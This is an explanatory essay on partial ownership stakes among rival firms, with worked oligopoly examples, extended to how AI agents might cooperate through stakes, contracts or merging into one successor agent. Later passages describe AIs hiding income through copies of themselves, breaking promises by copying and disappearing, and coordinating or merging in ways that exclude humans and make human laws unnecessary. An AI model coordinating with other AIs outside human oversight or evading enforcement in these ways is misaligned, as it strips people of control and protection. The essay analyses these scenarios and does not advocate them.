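### When the firms have different costs

A stake can also benefit both sides in a larger quantity market if the buyer has higher costs than the target. Suppose firm 1 has a unit cost of 30, and firms 2 and 3 have unit costs of 10. Without stakes, firm 1 makes 7.5 units and earns 56, and the other two earn 756 each. If firm 1 buys 25% of firm 2, it cuts its output to 2 units and its own production earns 19, while firm 2 earns 860. Their combined profit rises from 813 to 879 because some production moves from firm 1 to firm 2, which has lower costs.

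Customers lose about 113 because the price rises from 37.5 to 39.3, but the three firms together gain about 171. Ma and colleagues show more generally that such a stake can raise the combined welfare of customers and firms when the firm buying it is inefficient enough. It can't if the buyer is the most efficient firm and each firm's unit cost is constant, because production then moves to firms with higher costs.

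They also give an example in which firm 1 can't profitably arrange a stake in either of its two rivals separately, but can if it buys 10% of one and 40% of the other. The two stakes raise the three firms' combined profit by about 7%. Each seller benefits because the stake sold by the other makes firm 1 compete less aggressively, so a broker who could arrange both deals together might succeed where separate negotiations would fail.

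### Betting against a rival

If buying a stake in a rival loses money, shorting the rival might make money. A short seller borrows a company's shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back later at a lower price. The short seller gains when the company does badly, so a firm that shorts its rival puts a negative weight on the rival's profit.

In Clayton and Jorgensen's model, two firms choose their positions in each other, long or short, see what the other has chosen, and then choose quantities. If firm 1 shorts a third of firm 2 in the two-firm market, it has a reason to produce more. Firm 2 expects this and cuts its output. Firm 1 produces 36 units and earns 972, and firm 2 produces 27 and earns 729. Firm 1's gain comes from firm 2's lower output, so it doesn't need to profit from the short position itself.

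Firm 2 has the same incentive. If both take short positions of a third, each makes 33.75 units and earns 759, less than the 900 they would earn without any positions. This is the equilibrium for identical products, and the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. Customers benefit because the price falls from 40 to 32.5. A ban on holding a position in a rival would therefore raise prices in this model, although it could also attract new competitors. For example, a firm would enter a market with one incumbent at a cost of 800 if it expected to earn 900, but not 759.

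Clayton and Jorgensen find that firms choose ordinary stakes when their products are complements, meaning that customers want more of one when they have more of the other. Suppose each firm's price is 100 minus its own output plus half of the other firm's. Each firm then chooses a one-third stake in the other, even if it must pay full value for it. Each firm's price falls from 70 to 66.25, and its profit rises from 3,600 to 3,797. Each firm produces more because its output raises the other's profit, and it now owns a share of that profit.

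This suggests that self-interested agents would adopt stakes most readily where their work is complementary. Two agents that compete for the same customers need stakes more, but if they chose their positions separately, each might prefer to bet against the other. Clayton and Jorgensen's result depends on the firms choosing separately. A contract that bound both to a swap and banned short positions would leave both better off.

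### Which stakes would last

Economists can ask which stakes would survive renegotiation, rather than what each firm would buy separately. A set of stakes is pairwise stable if no two firms can raise their combined profit by changing the stake one holds in the other.

Qin, Zhang and Zhu, in *On Pairwise Stability and Anti-Competitiveness of Cross-Holdings in Oligopoly*, find that when two firms compete on quantity, the only stable outcome, under certain conditions, is the monopoly outcome. With a one-sided stake, this is because the firms can always gain by increasing the stake a little more. Combined profit rises from 1,874 when firm 1 owns 25% of firm 2 to 1,944 at 50%. It approaches the monopoly profit of 2,025 as the stake approaches 100%, when firm 1 produces almost nothing and relies on firm 2's profits.

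With three firms, a wide range of outcomes is stable, including the one without stakes and the one that would arise if only two firms competed. Qin and colleagues also show that the ordinary Cournot outcome is stable with four or more firms.

These results describe deals between two firms at a time. With three equal firms, if firm 1 took a 25% stake in firm 2, their combined profit would fall from 1,012.50 to 1,008, so the market without stakes is pairwise stable. But all three would gain if they signed a swap together. Agents that can write one contract for a whole group may therefore agree to stakes that pairs of firms would not.

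### Owners who gain when their firms lose

A firm may also buy into a rival because the purchase benefits whoever controls the firm. Suppose a founder controls firm 1 in the two-firm market but owns only half of it, and personally buys 25% of firm 2 for 150. If she runs firm 1 to maximise her own income, the firm puts a weight of 0.5 on firm 2's profit and makes only 18 units. Her total income, after paying for the shares, rises from 450 to 498. The income of firm 1's other shareholders falls from 450 to 324.

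Souam and co-authors find that a controlling shareholder can gain from such a purchase while minority shareholders of one or both firms lose. In their model, partial acquisitions always lower the two firms' joint profit. If firm 1 had bought the shares instead of its controlling owner, its weight on firm 2 would have been 0.25. According to *Strategic Stake Acquisitions in Rival Firms*, buying personally softens competition more than buying through the firm and lets the controlling owner keep the gains, but it can anger minority shareholders so much that the owner loses control.

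An owner's willingness to buy a stake is therefore weak evidence that the stake benefits the firm. The same would be true of an AI agent that negotiated stakes for a company or user and received part of the income itself.

### Why others must see the stake, and why it must be hard to sell

A stake changes how a rival behaves only if the rival knows about it. In the two-firm market with differing products, firm 1 gained from a one-sided stake because firm 2 expected it to charge more and raised its own price. If firm 1 bought the same stake secretly and paid full value, firm 2 would keep its price at 40. Firm 1 would still raise its price to about 41.9, and its operating profit would fall from 1,200 to 1,195. A secret short position would also fail, because the rival wouldn't know to retreat.

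Firms that swap stakes know about each other's stakes at the start, but each also needs to know that the other still holds its stake. Suppose two firms in the quantity market each give the other 20% of their earnings, resulting in profit weights of 0.25 and incomes of 959. Firm 1 then openly sells its claim on firm 2 to an investor for what the claim will actually earn. Firm 1 no longer cares about firm 2's profit and expands, while firm 2 cuts back because it still holds a claim on firm 1. Firm 1's income, including the proceeds of the sale, rises to 1,018, and firm 2's falls to 857, less than the 900 it would have earned without the swap. If both firms sell, both return to 900.

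Firm 1 gains from the sale because firm 2 can see it. If firm 2 didn't know, it would keep making 27.7 units, and firm 1's income would fall to 949, unless the investor also didn't know and overpaid. Making stakes public therefore isn't enough in a quantity market. The contract also has to prevent resale, or cancel firm 2's obligations if firm 1 sells.

When firms set prices for differentiated products, the temptation to sell the claim disappears. After the same 20% swap, each firm has an income of 1,250. If firm 1 openly sold its claim, firm 2 would lower its price in response, and firm 1's income would fall to 1,234.

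A ban on resale would also have to cover arrangements with the same effect. A firm could keep its stake and short the same number of shares, or promise the income from the stake to someone else. AI agents could pass income through other agents or copies of themselves, so a record of who formally holds each claim wouldn't be enough to show whose incentives it affects.

### Trade, stakes or a merger

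Agents that want to cooperate could also trade or merge. According to Dai (2008), trade requires bargaining and contract enforcement, and some deals fail because one side knows something the other doesn't. Merging two companies avoids some of these problems but raises agency costs, the losses that occur when the people who run a company pursue their own interests instead of its owners'. Dai argues that AIs could avoid ongoing agency costs, because a successor built to maximise the agreed utility function would have no other interests. Dai also expects checking the successor to be much easier than proving what code an existing AI runs. If so, any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a single agent.

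The merger paradox is an obstacle to forming that single agent. If two firms in the three-firm market merge, they earn 900 between them, while the firm that stays out earns 900 alone. But a merger can bring savings that stakes can't, since the partners stop bargaining and policing each other and can pool what they know. If merging lowered firms 1 and 2's unit cost from 10 to about 7.3, they would break even, and any larger saving would make the merger worthwhile even if firm 3 stayed out. Dai's argument implies that AIs could save much more than companies do, so the paradox may delay merging without preventing it.

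Sceptics doubt that the AIs could carry out the check. An advanced AI might behave as though it maximised a utility function, but the function could be spread through a neural network in a form that nobody can write down. Dai has replied that the AIs may not need to write it down, because they could isolate the parts of each network that encode its goals and train the successor on a weighted average of the two outputs. To bargain over the weights, though, they would probably have to understand what those parts do. Dai expects that AIs with separable goals would outcompete AIs whose goals can't be separated from the rest of the network, because they would be nearly as intelligent and could cooperate better.

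This is a reasonable argument about competition in the long run, but it assumes that making an AI's goals separable would reduce its ability only slightly, and nobody knows whether that's true. It also doesn't help two existing AIs that need to cooperate now but don't have separable goals.

The sceptics' other objection is that AIs may be worse than humans at keeping agreements. People have bodies, which makes it hard for them to hide from a government or deny who they are, while a program that can copy itself anywhere could break a promise and disappear. AIs may also have a wider range of goals than humans, which would make it harder for them to predict each other. But the risk of broken promises is at least as serious for trade and stakes as for a merger, because trade and stakes rely on promises for as long as they last and a merger relies on them only until it is complete.

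| | Ordinary trade | Stakes | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agents must agree on | The terms of each exchange | A percentage for each, and a ban on resale | A weight for each goal |
| What they must check | Whether each side delivered | Earnings, for as long as the stakes last | The successor and the assets handed over, once |
| Whether they must read each other's goals | No | No | Yes |
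| What a cheated agent can lose | One exchange | Income, until it notices | Everything it handed over |

The last row matters most when the check is unreliable. In the two-firm market, an even merger would be worth 1,012.50 a round to each agent, and a swap with weights of 0.25 is worth 959. If agent A thinks the successor is more than about 5% likely to secretly serve only B, A should prefer the swap, assuming the swap is safe and A is risk-neutral. If merging also doubled the combined profit, A could accept a risk of up to about 53%. Proponents and sceptics of merging therefore disagree about how much merging adds and how often the check would fail, and neither side has measured these.

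Stakes are most useful to agents that can't read each other's goals but can verify each other's earnings. Their drawbacks include ongoing audits and weaker effort from agents that give away part of their output. If two agents only need to settle a few actions that both can observe, a contract about those actions avoids the loss of effort. In the quantity market, two agents that could enforce limits of 22.5 units each would get the whole gain from merging without holding stakes in each other.

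The choice would also affect people outside the agreement. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* responds to Robin Hanson's suggestion that humans could live comfortably on their property among far more capable robots, as long as the robots used the same laws with each other as with people. AIs that had merged would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so there would be little reason to expect those laws to survive. AIs that held stakes in one another would still need ownership records and someone to enforce their claims, but they could set up such a system without including humans.
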